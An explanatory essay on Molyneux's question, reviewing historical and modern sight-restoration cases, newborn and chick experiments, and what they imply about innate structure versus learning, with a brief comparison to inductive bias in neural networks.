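# What sight-restoration studies reveal about innate structure and data in learning

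## What can giving sight to a blind person tell us about learning?

Sight-restoration studies follow people who were born blind or nearly blind and gained sight through treatment in childhood or later. Most had cataracts, a clouding of the lens of the eye, and surgeons removed the clouded lenses. "Late-sighted" refers to all of these people, and "newly sighted" refers to them in their first days or weeks after treatment.

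Psychologists study people who gain sight late because babies grow and look at the same time, which makes it hard to tell whether growth or visual experience produced a given ability. A twelve-year-old who has just had cataract surgery has had twelve years of growth, touch and language but almost no experience of seeing. If she can do something in her first hour of seeing, visual practice did not teach it to her. If she needs months, practice probably did. If she never manages it, she may have missed something that had to happen early in life. Artificial networks that learn to recognise pictures from examples raise the same question of how much ability comes from the examples and how much from the way engineers built the networks.

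### Molyneux's question

William Molyneux, an Irish scientist and politician whose wife had gone blind in the first year of their marriage, raised this question in a letter to the philosopher John Locke on 7 July 1688, before there was evidence to answer it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Problem*, Locke never answered that letter. Molyneux sent a simpler version in 1693, and Locke printed it in the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694). In it, a man born blind, now an adult, has learned by touch to tell a cube from a sphere of the same metal and nearly the same size. The man gains his sight while the two objects are on a table, and Locke asks whether he could name each correctly "by his sight, before he touched them".

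Molyneux answered no, because the man knows how a cube feels but has not yet learned that a corner that presses unevenly on his hand will look like a corner to his eye. Locke agreed, and added in the surrounding passage that when we look at a globe of one colour, the eye supplies only a flat circle with varied shading, which long habit turns into a solid ball so fast that we never notice. The newly sighted man has no such habit. Matthen and Cohen, in *Many Molyneux Questions*, discuss the philosopher John Mackie's suggestion that Locke might therefore have said yes if the test had used flat circles and squares.

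George Berkeley also said no, but for a much more radical reason. In *An Essay Towards a New Theory of Vision* (1709) he argued that we see only light and colour, and that sight and touch have no idea in common. A seen square and a felt square share a name, and we learn to connect them through experience. Berkeley then used the problem against Locke, who held that we get the idea of shape through both senses. If the two squares were the same sort of thing, the blind man would recognise the seen one at once, because he would already have the idea from touch. So either they differ in kind or Locke and Molyneux had the wrong answer. This is a good argument, and Locke's best reply is his point about flat appearances, since a cube seen at an angle does not appear as a square.

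In his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that the man could tell the cube from the sphere by sight if he were told that both were in front of him and had time to think. He could reason that a cube has eight points that stand out from the rest of its surface and a sphere has none, whether he sees or touches them. Leibniz pointed out that blind people learn geometry by touch, that a paralysed person could learn it by sight alone, and that the two geometries agree. He concluded that they must rest on the same ideas, even though the sensory images differ.

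Leibniz was answering a somewhat different question from Locke's. He granted that the man might be too dazzled and confused to succeed at first, and Ehli points out in *Leibniz and the Molyneux Problem* (2020) that he required neither instant recognition nor recognition without inference. Ehli also warns against reading Leibniz as saying that the man simply matches felt smoothness to seen smoothness, since whether the two correspond is what's in dispute. Berkeley had already conceded part of the point. He held that a visible square is better suited than a visible circle to represent a tangible square, because it has four parts to stand for the tangible square's four, much as a written word has letters for its sounds. But he thought the man would find the question unintelligible, because nothing the man saw would suggest a solid body to him.

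### Why the answer does not settle the dispute about innateness

Cain's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* defines a nativist about some body of knowledge as someone who holds that the knowledge belongs to a person's initial state or develops from that state without input from the environment. An empiricist holds that the knowledge comes from experience. It is wrong to count a "yes" as support for nativism or a "no" as support for empiricism.

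Schwenkler (2015), in a commentary on *Multimodal Theories of Recognition and Their Relation to Molyneux's Question*, supports the psychologist Nicholas Altieri's case against it. A nativist who believes that babies are born with both visual and tactile knowledge of shape, but in two formats with no built-in translation, should predict that the man fails. Only a nativist who also believes that sight and touch share a common format for shape, or translate automatically into one, has to predict success. Success wouldn't require an inborn link either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Question* describes John Campbell's view that the man would succeed because the shape of the object itself gives both experiences their character.

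The man may also fail because he does not see well enough. Schwenkler raises this objection to the best-known modern test, in which Held and colleagues (2011) found that newly sighted patients could not match what they saw to what they had felt.

"Innate" can refer to the brain's initial wiring, meaning which cells connect to which before any experience. In the visual system, neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points on the cortex, which gives the brain a map of the visual field. Someone could have a perfect map without knowing anything about objects such as cubes.

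Innate structure can also refer to the rules for how connections change in response to input, and to the ages at which they change easily. A person might have no inborn link between felt and seen shapes but form one after an afternoon of handling objects. An experimenter who first tested that person a week later couldn't distinguish them from someone born with the link.

It can also refer to knowledge of particular facts, such as that objects continue to exist when hidden. Cain describes a classic 1985 experiment in which Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman showed four-month-old babies a screen swinging through a half-circle until the babies got bored. The experimenters then put a block in the screen's path. The babies looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the hidden block than when the block stopped it. Nativists take this as evidence that the babies expected the block to still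 be there.

Leibniz made part of this distinction. Locke had compared the understanding to a dark room with a few small openings for images, and Leibniz added a screen, already folded and under tension. The folds stood for innate knowledge, which is content. The tension, which made the screen react to each new image, is closer to a learning rule. Here, "prior structure" means everything a learner has before the experience in question, whether wiring, rules, timetable or content.

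### What a cataract does

A dense cataract is a clouded lens that scatters light like frosted glass. The person can tell day from night and perhaps the direction of a lamp, but no edges, shapes or faces reach the retina. Doctors call this lack of patterned input, in one eye or both, visual deprivation. A congenital cataract is present from birth, while a developmental cataract forms later in childhood, after a period of normal sight.

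Surgery repairs the eye's optics but leaves the brain as it was. Amblyopia is poor vision that remains in an eye after doctors correct the optical fault, because the visual brain developed without clear input from that eye. It can follow a cataract in one eye, as it did in the 17 children tested in *Eye-hand coordination during visually-guided reaching in children with monocular deprivation amblyopia*.

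Amblyopia is one reason to think that timing matters. A sensitive period is a span of development in which experience affects the brain unusually strongly. It is called a critical period if missing that experience causes lasting loss. Researchers first worked out the biology by depriving animals of sight at different ages. *Long-term effects of early/late-onset visual deprivation* lists three periods that Lewis and Maurer distinguished in people: when vision drives normal development, when deprivation does damage, and when recovery is possible. These periods need not coincide, and they differ between abilities. *Motion perception*, a review of how that ability develops, reports that deprivation can harm letter-chart reading until at least age 10, and sensitivity to light at the edge of vision into adolescence.

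The logMAR score measures acuity, the finest detail a person can resolve. It is the base-10 logarithm of the smallest gap the person can see, measured in arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). A person with normal 20/20 vision can resolve a gap of about one arcminute, which gives a score of log₁₀ 1 = 0. A person with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet away to read what a normal eye reads at 200 feet, so they need gaps 10 times wider and score log₁₀ 10 = 1.0. A person with 20/400 vision scores about 1.3. Higher scores mean worse vision, and every extra 0.3 doubles the size of the smallest visible detail.

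### The patients and their comparison groups

Children with congenital cataracts in rich countries rarely wait long for surgery. At the University Hospital in Essen, Germany, surgeons operated on children with cataracts in both eyes at a median age of 3.4 months, according to *Long-Term Visual Acuity in Young Children After Lensectomy for Congenital Cataract*. In India, the mean age has been about 48 months, and only a fifth of the children have surgery in their first year, according to *An electrophysiological biomarker for the classification of cataract-reversal patients* (Sourav, Bottari and colleagues, 2020). Most people in studies of late-restored sight therefore come from poorer countries.

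Project Prakash, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, finds Indian children with treatable blindness and studies their vision after treatment. By 2013 it had screened more than 40,000 children and operated on over 400, according to *Restoring Vision through “Project Prakash”* (Sinha, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2013). Its great advantage is that researchers can study patients from the start. *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following* reports tests on four patients before surgery and again a month later, so that each served as his or her own comparison.

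A second group of researchers, from the University of Hamburg and the L V Prasad Eye Institute in Hyderabad, mostly tests people years after surgery. Its special contribution is a control group of patients with developmental cataracts, who also had clouded vision and surgery but saw normally as infants. *Plasticity of the Dorsal “Spatial” Stream in Visually Deprived Individuals* describes an experiment by Ellemberg and colleagues that illustrates what such a control can show. Patients who lacked patterned vision for the first 3 to 8 months of life were later poor at judging the overall direction of many small moving elements. Patients who lost patterned vision at some age between 8 and 57 months, after a normal start, were not. Total time without sight cannot explain this difference.

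The Ethiopian patients had surgery late too. One experiment in *Visual experience shapes the Bouba-Kiki effect and the size-weight illusion* compared 23 of them, who were 9.8 years old on average at surgery, with 17 people blind from early in life and with sighted controls.

The Canadian patients, by contrast, had surgery in infancy and were tested many years later. One patient in *Altered representation of facial expressions after early visual deprivation* went 48 days without patterned vision and later had 20/32 acuity (0.2 logMAR) in each eye. If patients like this still have trouble with a visual task after two decades of seeing, lack of practice is a poor explanation.

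| Congenital-cataract patients compared with | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| Themselves before surgery | An effect of gaining sight, or of practice with the test |
| Developmental-cataract patients | An effect of missing vision early rather than later |
| People who remain blind | An effect of late visual experience |
| Sighted people | Some effect of the whole history, cause unknown |
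| Sighted people, after surgery in infancy | An effect of missing the first weeks or months |

### What can go wrong

Five problems recur across these studies. Four mainly make failures hard to interpret. The other is uncertainty about when the blindness began, which makes it hard to interpret cases where a patient seems to see well at once.

Most of these children were not examined at birth, so doctors infer when blindness began from family history, parents' memories and nystagmus, an involuntary to-and-fro eye movement that usually signals early deprivation. *Active Vision in Sight Recovery Individuals* notes that classifying patients in retrospect carries some uncertainty. *Typical resting-state activity of the brain requires visual input* excluded one participant after it emerged that the cataracts had not been dense. Cataracts can also partly dissolve. Among the 20 Ethiopian patients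 in *Recalibrating vision-for-action requires years after sight restoration from congenital cataracts*, the best acuity before surgery was 3.4 cycles per degree, meaning 3.4 pairs of light and dark stripes in each degree of view. That is poor sight, roughly 0.95 logMAR if normal vision is 30 cycles per degree, but it is enough to see patterns.

Sourav and colleagues looked for an objective check in the brain's electrical response to a striped disc. The response's second wave, the P1, was smaller in the congenital group, and a classifier based on it ranked a congenital patient above a developmental one about 85% of the time. This helps, but the classifier learned from cases clinicians had already sorted by the usual signs.

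Poor acuity is another problem. Converted to logMAR, average acuity in the first experiment by Sourav and colleagues was about 0.6 for the congenital group and 0.13 for the developmental group. Even the best control group therefore sees much more sharply than the patients, so an experimenter who wants to rule out blur has to blur the pictures for the controls or make the shapes very large. Nystagmus also makes testing harder, because eyes that keep moving have difficulty staying on a target.

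The samples are tiny. Five girls took part in the Prakash experiment in *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task*, because five were attending the boarding school at the time. One had had surgery seven years earlier, and the others one or two years earlier. One experiment in *The size-weight illusion is unimpaired* included seven patients. With so few participants, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, and one unusual child can shift the average a lot.

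Many of the patients also missed school. *Scholastic status of congenitally blind children following sight surgery* reports that regular schools turned several Prakash children away even after surgery, partly because the children did not know print. A child who has never used a picture book may do badly on a picture-based test for reasons unrelated to vision. Comparison groups do not always control for this, since Sourav and colleagues tested their patients in Hyderabad but recruited their sighted controls in Hamburg.

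The last problem is that a brain that has spent ten years without sight has developed differently, whereas Molyneux imagined a man with a normal brain whose only defect was in his eyes. This is the most serious problem because better equipment cannot remove it. *Anatomical and Functional Impacts of Congenital Bilateral Visual Deprivation* describes changes even in regions that process smell. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shaun Gallagher answers Molyneux's question with a "no" because the visual cortex has deteriorated from disuse. If he is right, a late-sighted person's failure may reflect abilities lost through blindness and tell us little about the abilities a newborn has.

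### The same question for machines

A deep neural network is a program made of many layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, weighted by the strengths of its connections, and passes a result to the next layer. In the simplest case, the strengths start out random. During training, a computer repeatedly runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts every strength slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps a very large number of times. The examples are the training data, and they play the part that sensory exposure plays for a child.

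Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples, so examples alone can't determine how to treat a new case. A learner's inductive bias is whatever in its design makes it favor some of those rules over others. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image, so what it learns about an edge in the top left corner carries over to the bottom right. A network without that feature has to learn from data that the two edges are the same pattern. Inductive bias therefore affects sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. A network that needs a thousand pictures to reach a certain accuracy is far more sample-efficient than one that needs a hundred thousand.

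Scaling means improving a model by making it larger and giving it more data and computation, rather than by changing its design. Even before training, networks of this kind have wiring and a learning rule with a timetable, both chosen by engineers. Cain notes that many people see such networks as a form of radical empiricism, and they have a point about content, since a network with random connection strengths contains no information about cubes. Scaling keeps the basic design, so anyone who expects it to produce general competence is assuming that the existing structure is good enough for the network to learn the rest from data.

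## Can newly sighted people recognise by sight what they know by touch?

Molyneux's question remained a thought experiment until surgeons began to publish accounts of patients they had cured of blindness. For more than two centuries, nearly all the evidence came from single patients, often reported by the surgeon who had operated, and much of it is unreliable.

### The early patients

The English eye surgeon Roger Grant advertised in 1709 that he had given sight to a 20-year-old man born blind. Leffler, Schwartz and Grzybowski write in The Ophthalmologist that the man had only a speck on his cornea, the clear front of the eye. He had never been completely blind, and his sight barely improved. A certificate in which a local clergyman vouched for the cure was forged.

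The most famous patient is a 13-year-old boy whom the London surgeon William Cheselden treated in 1727 by couching, or pushing the clouded lens out of the line of sight. Cheselden wrote in *An Account of Some Observations Made by a Young Gentleman* that the boy at first could not tell one thing from another by sight, however different their shapes, and thought that everything he saw was touching his eyes. He kept forgetting which was the cat and which was the dog. Eventually he picked up the cat, which he knew by feel, looked at it closely and told it he would know it next time. About two months after the operation, he realised that pictures represented solid things. He was amazed to find that they felt flat, and asked "which was the lying Sense, Feeling, or Seeing?"

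Berkeley claimed the case as support for his theory. But Cheselden never showed the boy a cube and a sphere, and the full title of his report leaves open whether the boy was born blind or lost his sight very early. Leffler and his co-authors think the case is worthless. They use a newspaper notice of March 1727 to identify the boy as Daniel Dolins, whose father knew Berkeley. Dolins's tutor said the boy had been blind only from the age of two. The tutor and another surgeon, Peter Kennedy, also reported complications after the operation, and the boy's sight never improved.

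The three also suspect that Berkeley helped to write the report, because it misspells Cheselden's name and uses "we". That is weak evidence, since a printer can misspell a name. The tutor's testimony is much more damaging. If he was right, the boy could see for his first two years and had no useful sight afterwards, so his failure to recognise shapes has no bearing on Molyneux's question. The report's account of the boy acknowledging his father's likeness in a miniature would also have to be invented.

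August Franz, a physician from Leipzig, did test a patient with a cube and a sphere. His *Memoir of the Case of a Gentleman Born Blind* (1841) describes a 17-year-old who had cataracts in both eyes from birth. Childhood operations had destroyed one eye and failed to clear the other. Franz removed the obstruction from the surviving eye in July 1840. When the young man first opened it, on the third day, he saw a bright, confused field in which everything seemed to move, and the light hurt so much that he shut the eye at once. Franz waited some weeks, until the young man could look at things without pain, before starting his experiments.

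Franz drew a square with a circle inside it and a triangle inside the circle, and the patient named all three. Franz then placed a solid cube and a sphere, each four inches across, three feet away. The patient studied them and called one a square and the other a disc. When Franz swapped the cube for a flat disc, the patient saw no difference between the disc and the sphere. He took a pyramid seen face-on for a triangle, but when Franz turned it to show two sides, the patient said he had no idea what it was and gave up. He was astonished when he later held the three solids, because he knew them well by touch.

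Mackie's reading of Locke would predict roughly this result, success on flat shapes and failure on solid ones. The patient also said he could not form the idea of a square or a disc until he felt a sensation in his fingertips, as if he were touching the objects. He may have worked out the answer, as Leibniz said a newly sighted person could, rather than simply seen it.

*Visual Outcomes in Delayed Ophthalmic Procedures After Early and Prolonged Childhood Blindness* (2025), a review of 11 patients treated as adults, points out that Franz did not say whether he ran more than one trial. Even so, the patient is unlikely to have guessed, because he described the shapes in his own words instead of choosing between two answers. The delay before the test is a bigger weakness, because for several weeks he could see with one eye and touch things freely, which gave him plenty of opportunity to learn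 how familiar things look.

The same review includes a woman treated in 1826 at the age of 46, who could see that a pencil case and a key were there but could not tell them apart, and a man treated at 52, known as S.B., who did far better. In *Molyneux's Question and the Semantics of Seeing*, Brogaard, Chomanski and Gatzia report that S.B. could name almost everything in his hospital room, read the time from the wall clock, and recognise capital letters he had learned by touch. He had previously told the time by feeling the hands of a watch with no glass. But S.B. had seen for roughly the first ten months of his life, and he had had some weeks of sight in one eye by the time psychologists examined him. A patient like this can show that people eventually use tactile knowledge to see, but not what happens at first sight.

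### Five patients in India

Held and colleagues designed their 2011 experiment to avoid these problems. Their five patients, recruited through Project Prakash, were four boys aged 8, 12, 14 and 17 with dense congenital cataracts in both eyes, and a 16-year-old girl whose corneas had been cloudy since birth. Before treatment, all five could tell light from dark and two could tell where a bright light was coming from, but none could make out shapes. Surgeons gave the boys artificial lenses and the girl a corneal transplant. Afterwards, the finest detail the patients could resolve at close range ranged from 0.24 to 0.54 degrees, about 14 to 32 times coarser than normal (roughly 1.2 to 1.5 logMAR).

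The experimenters used large objects to get around this. They made 20 pairs of solid shapes from a children's building set similar to Lego, each between 6 and 20 degrees wide when seen from 30 centimetres. Even the smallest was eleven times as wide as the finest detail that the patient with the poorest sight could resolve. The background was plain white, so the patients did not have to separate an object from clutter.

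In each trial the patient examined one object, then had to pick it out when the experimenter presented it again alongside the other object in its pair. In one condition the patient examined all the objects by touch, and in another by sight. The third condition tested cross-modal transfer, with the patient feeling the first object and then trying to pick it out by sight. Testing took place within 48 hours of the operation on the first eye.

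The patients averaged 98% correct when they matched touch to touch and 92% when they matched sight to sight. They averaged 58% when they matched touch to sight, where guessing would give 50%. None of the five did reliably better than guessing on this last task.

These results fit either a weak ability or none. If every patient completed all 20 pairs, the group got 58 out of 100 right. Someone guessing would score at least that far from 50 about 13% of the time, so the result is no evidence of transfer. But it is also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 48% to 68%. The experiment does rule out transfer nearly as good as the patients' matching within a single sense.

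The researchers were able to retest three of the five, using new objects of the same kind and with no training in between. All three now did better than guessing, averaging around 80%. According to the test dates, one returned after five days, another after seven and the third after 140, although later accounts usually say that the improvement took five days. The evidence that newly sighted people learn to match touch to sight within about a week therefore comes from two boys.

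Even so, Yuri Ostrovsky, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2011) that the speed surprised him, given how patients do on other visual tasks, such as perceiving faces.

Held and colleagues concluded that the answer to Molyneux's question is "likely negative". They argued that any link between sight and touch that exists before a person has used both is not enough to match a seen object to a felt one. However, they thought that learning was so fast because the nerve connections it needs might already be in place, and they pointed to cells in largely visual parts of the brain that also respond to other senses. In the terms used earlier, they proposed that the wiring and a learning rule are prior structure, while the actual pairings come from experience.

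They also suggested why such a design might be useful. A growing child's hands change size and a baby's eyesight sharpens over the first year, so fixed correspondences between sight and touch would soon be out of date, while continual relearning would let the child adjust. This is a reasonable argument for why evolution might favour learning here, but it isn't evidence that it did.

### Did the patients see the shapes at all?

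Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, accepts that the patients had no chance to link sight and touch before the test, but doubts that they saw the objects well enough for the test to be fair. Their 92% score for matching objects by sight alone was supposed to guarantee that they did, and he thinks it doesn't.

In *Do things look the way they feel?*, Schwenkler argues that patients could have matched objects in the sight-to-sight condition without seeing solid shapes. The objects did not move, and the patients saw them from roughly one angle, so they could match them by rough outline, colour or shadow, much as you can tell two distant objects apart without making out what either is. Touch, however, gives the patient a solid shape from all sides at once, and a patient who saw only patches and outlines would have nothing suitable to compare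 with it. In that case, the patients failed to match sight to touch because of their limited vision, and the experiment did not test the link between the two senses.

He supports this with another experiment by members of the same group, who showed three late-sighted patients pictures of shaded cubes and pyramids between two weeks and three months after treatment. The patients thought each face of a cube was a separate object. In photographs of familiar things, they pointed to regions of different colour or brightness as if these were different objects.

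Schwenkler is right that the 92% score doesn't prove that the patients saw solid shape. But the rapid improvement is hard to explain on his view. If the patients failed at first because they could not see solid shape, those who succeeded five or seven days later must have learned to see it by then. Yet he cites evidence that other patients still could not see it after two weeks or more. Held and colleagues used the same evidence to argue that the improved patients were relying on flat features available to both senses, such as corners, edges and curved segments. The patients could probably see many of those features on the second day, since they had to tell the objects apart somehow. If so, they did not yet link the corners they saw with the corners they felt.

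This reply is not decisive, for two reasons. First, the patients who split cubes into separate faces were looking at pictures. Real objects give more information about depth, especially to someone who can shift in the seat, as Held's patients could. Second, the researchers reported second scores only for touch to sight. The boys may also have become better at seeing flat shapes that week, as their eyes became steadier or they grew used to the light, and the results can't distinguish this from learning to link touch with sight. On balance, the experiment supports a "no" for these objects, but less strongly than the gap between 92% and 58% suggests.

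### Proposed repairs

Schwenkler proposed three changes. Experimenters would check that patients can recognise an object by sight from several angles, let the objects or the patients move, and, if necessary, use simpler shapes, either Molyneux's cube and sphere or flat figures.

The case for testing with moving objects rests largely on a man known as M.M., who lost his sight at three and regained it in one eye at 43. Five months after surgery, he described a still drawing of a cube as a square with lines, but he saw a cube immediately when the drawing moved as a solid cube would. Connolly (2013) replies that being able to use such depth cues months after surgery does not mean that a patient can use them on the first day. M.M. had also seen normally for three years as a child. If patients failed a test with moving objects, Schwenkler could repeat his original objection.

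Connolly prefers to test with flat shapes. Before surgery, the patient would learn by touch to recognise a circle and a square drawn in raised lines on paper, and after surgery would try to tell them apart by sight. This avoids the need to combine the faces of a solid or judge depth. The philosophers Denis Diderot, Gareth Evans and James van Cleve replaced the cube and sphere with a square and circle for the same reason.

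But this shifts some of the difficulty from sight to touch. Cheng (2015), in *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically*, observes that blind people know objects by touch as solid things and find raised-line drawings hard to interpret. According to Cheng, most blind children make many mistakes even with simple shapes, and it is not obvious to many of them that an outline has to be continuous. Cheng thinks enough training before surgery could solve this. That seems right, and the training would not compromise the experiment, because it involves no vision.

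Clarke (2016), in *Investigating what felt shapes look like*, raises a harder problem, which is that even a correct match may not show that a patient recognises by sight what he knows by touch. Suppose he feels a brick with many studs on top, then looks at two blurry objects and picks the busier one. He has found the right answer by reasoning, and his experience of shape by sight may have nothing in common with his experience by touch. Simple shapes make this reasoning easier, since to choose between a square and a circle he need only notice that one of them has four of something. Two years after his operation, M.M. said he had become better at guessing what he saw but was still guessing.

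Whether a correct answer reached by reasoning counts depends on the question. It would have satisfied Leibniz, but it would be a false positive for someone asking whether seen and felt squares are alike in experience. Clarke suggests using known differences to tell perception from reasoning. Perception is faster and, unlike reasoning, does not change with what the person believes. An experimenter could therefore time the answers. Using pairs of shapes with the same number of corners, such as a square and a long rectangle, would also make counting useless, though people could still reason in other ways.

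Brogaard and her co-authors think that part of the dispute is about the word "see". Someone may see an object in a purely visual sense, as an arrangement of shapes and colours, or in a sense that depends on background knowledge, including how a given solid looks from a given side. Newly sighted patients can see in the first sense without seeing in the second. Franz's patient seems to have done so when looking at the turned pyramid.

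### Later tests on children

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2016), who again included Ostrovsky, studied a single child in *Rapid Integration of Tactile and Visual Information by a Newly Sighted Child*. According to the summary in *The size-weight illusion is unimpaired*, the child could recognise objects and match them across touch and sight within three days of gaining vision. This shortens the time that learning seems to need, but it doesn't rule out learning, because a child with free hands has many chances in three days to look at something while holding it. The result is also compatible with the failure of Held's five patients, who had had at most two days of sight.

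In *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, Maimon, Netzer and colleagues (2023) tested children at a hospital in Quiha, Ethiopia. Two boys, aged 11 and 13, had been born with cataracts in both eyes. Each felt a wooden block inside an opaque bag and then pointed to the matching one of two blocks on a table. The researchers repeated the task with flat pictures of the blocks on a screen. Both boys scored 9 out of 10, a score that guessing would match or beat only about 1% of the time.

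One boy was tested five days after his operation and the other four days after his. At least one of Held's patients went from guessing to success in that time, so quick learning could explain the boys' scores. The hospital setting also prevented the researchers from testing the boys before surgery.

There is also some doubt about how blind the boys had been. Five days after his operation, the younger one had 6/6 vision in his left eye, which is normal acuity, or 0 logMAR. In an Indian study cited in *Visual Outcomes in Delayed Ophthalmic Procedures After Early and Prolonged Childhood Blindness*, children with dense early cataracts who had surgery at eight or older averaged a much poorer 1.32 logMAR afterwards. An eye that has never received a patterned image should not reach normal acuity within a week. Maimon and colleagues acknowledge that medical records are often poor in such places,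 and they propose identifying early blindness by testing whether the two eyes work together. Neither boy's eyes did, which is some evidence that his cataracts were early. But a girl who had lost sight in one eye through an injury also failed one of these tests.

A third boy makes the results even harder to interpret. He was born with a cataract in only one eye, and his other eye had normal acuity, so he had spent 14 years looking at things while he handled them. If he used his good eye for the task, he should have found it easy. He scored 6 out of 10, and someone guessing would score at least that well more than a third of the time. Either the task was more confusing than it sounds, or ten trials are too few to tell us much about any one child.

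### Newborn babies

Studying babies avoids the problem of testing a brain that has spent ten years without sight. In 1979 the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Richard Borton let babies about a month old suck on either a smooth pacifier or one with small knobs, without seeing it. The babies then saw large models of both shapes and looked longer at the one that matched their pacifier.

In 2003, Arlette Streri and Édouard Gentaz reported a similar result with newborns who felt objects with their hands. They repeatedly put a small object in a baby's right hand, out of sight, until the baby held it for less and less time, a sign of habituation, or losing interest in something familiar. They then showed the baby that object and a new one, and the babies looked longer at the new one.

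If these results hold, people are born with some ability to recognise by sight what they have felt. However, Maurer, Stager and Mondloch (1999) could not reproduce the pacifier result with babies of the same age. Spence and Di Stefano (2024), in *Old and new versions of the Molyneux question*, conclude from such failures that there is little convincing evidence that people are born with this ability. They suspect that people learn to match shapes across the senses much as they learn other associations, such as which sounds go with which sights.

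Another problem is that the month-old babies looked longer at the familiar shape, while the newborns looked longer at the unfamiliar one. Psychologists have reasons to expect either preference, depending on how long the baby has had to get bored with the familiar shape. But if a preference in either direction counts as recognition, a positive result is more likely to occur by chance.

Streri, de Hevia and colleagues (2013), in *What do We Know about Neonatal Cognition?*, defend the idea of early competence by distinguishing abilities that the environment reveals from abilities that it teaches. If a baby can see a shape minutes after birth, the ability was already there and light only revealed it. If the baby needs weeks of seeing first, the ability was learned. The distinction is useful, but the matching experiments cannot fully separate the two kinds of ability, because even a baby two or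 three days old has had some time to see and feel things together, and a one-month-old has had a great deal.

### Chicks hatched in the dark

Experimenters can control an animal's exposure completely. In *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024) used domestic chicks, which hatch with well-developed eyes and can walk within hours. A day or so in the dark does not harm their vision, so their success or failure would be evidence about a healthy visual system. The experiment also depended on filial imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to whatever it meets first and later approaches it without a reward.

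The chicks hatched in complete darkness, each in its own box with two wooden cubes five centimetres wide. Some chicks had smooth cubes, while others had cubes with twelve metal bolts each, sticking out by a centimetre. A separate group of 34 chicks, filmed with infrared cameras, spent about 59% of their time touching the cubes.

After at least 24 hours, the experimenters carried each chick in a lightproof box to a lit arena, where it saw for the first time. The arena had a smooth cube in one corner and a bumpy cube in another. The cubes turned slowly on platforms behind a mesh, so the chick could see all their sides but not touch them. Schwenkler had wanted the human patients to see this sort of movement. The experimenters put a plastic box with twelve bolts fixed into it behind the smooth cube and an empty box behind the bumpy cube, so that both corners contained the same materials.

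Of the 103 chicks tested for six minutes each, 72 went close enough to one of the cubes to count. Chicks raised with smooth cubes spent 61% of their choosing time near the smooth cube, compared with 45% for chicks raised with bumpy cubes. A difference this large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand (p = 0.004). It appeared in the first minute, before the chicks had much time to learn about seeing.

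The effect is modest. The chicks raised with bumpy cubes split so evenly that their preference, taken alone, could be chance, and nearly a third of all the chicks made no choice. But the comparison between the groups is sound, because they differed only in what they had touched in the dark, and this changed what they approached in the light. No chick had ever seen and felt anything at the same time, so at least one kind of brain can carry something over from touch to sight without that experience.

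It is less clear whether the chicks solved Molyneux's problem, as the paper's title says they did. They had to tell a plain cube from one with lumps on it, not a cube from a sphere, so they did not need to know anything about corners or curvature. Philosophers traditionally distinguish properties such as shape, which both sight and touch seem to perceive directly, from properties such as roughness. A glossary on the website Love & Philosophy explicitly excludes roughness from the properties the two senses share. But a bolt that sticks out one centimetre from a five-centimetre cube is large enough to count as part of its shape, so the experiment falls somewhere between a test of shape and a test of roughness.

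The chicks may also have matched the amount of stimulation across the two senses. A bumpy cube gives the skin more varied stimulation than a smooth one, and it gives the eye more edges. A chick that linked more stimulation in touch to more in sight would pass the test without recognising shape. Spence and Di Stefano discuss a long-standing proposal of this kind, that strong stimuli in different senses resemble each other because they all make nerve cells fire more. They doubt that even this link is inborn in people. The same explanation could apply to the 1979 results with smooth and knobbed pacifiers. Versace's team could test this explanation by raising chicks with cubes or spheres, or with two arrangements of the same number of bolts.

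A paper in *Science* in February 2026 reported that naive chicks also match sounds to shapes. Most people pair the made-up word "bouba" with a rounded shape and "kiki" with a spiky one, and the chicks tended to approach the same shapes when they heard these sounds. The experiment tested hearing rather than touch, so it does not answer Molyneux's question, but it shows the same contrast between species. Spence and Di Stefano note that people with congenital cataracts do not match sounds to shapes this way immediately after surgery and begin to do so only gradually.

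There are two obvious explanations for why chicks succeed where newly sighted people fail. Chicks have to feed themselves and follow their mother almost at once, so they may hatch with links between touch and sight that human babies have time to learn. Or people may also be born with such links, but lose them, or lose the clear vision needed to use them, over years of blindness. The chicks had been in the dark for about a day, while Held's patients had gone without patterned vision for 8 to 17 years. Neither experiment can distinguish between these explanations. The newborn studies might have done so, but other researchers struggle to reproduce their results.

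### Which versions of the question have an answer?

The practical version of this question has a fairly good answer. A child who gains sight after years of dense cataracts will probably not be able, in the first two days, to pick out by sight a complicated object they have only felt. Within about a week, they may well be able to. The first claim is based on five patients and the second on only a few, but the results are consistent.

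The answer to Molyneux's own version of the question depends largely on what "immediately" means. Love & Philosophy separates two meanings. The word can mean as soon as the bandages come off. It can also mean that the person recognises the shape by perception alone, without inference or learned association, in which case it is fair to wait until they can see properly. If it means as soon as the bandages come off, the answer for people is probably no, although poor vision may be the whole reason.

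The question in its second meaning is still open for people. It is hard to settle through surgery because patients look at and touch things while the experimenter waits for their vision to settle. Held and colleagues asked whether the link would also form in someone who had seen and felt objects only on separate occasions. Testing this would answer the question, but it would require keeping a newly sighted child, for weeks, from looking at anything in his or her hands.

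Chicks can link touch to sight before they have used the two senses together, at least for smooth and bumpy objects. No experiment has convincingly shown that people can do this with cubes and spheres.

If newly sighted people cannot recognise by sight the shapes they know by touch, that would also leave open how sight and touch are related in everyone else. *Newly Sighted Perceivers and the Relation Between Sight and Touch* treats these as separate issues. People who grew up seeing might still perceive seen and felt squares as obviously the same shape.

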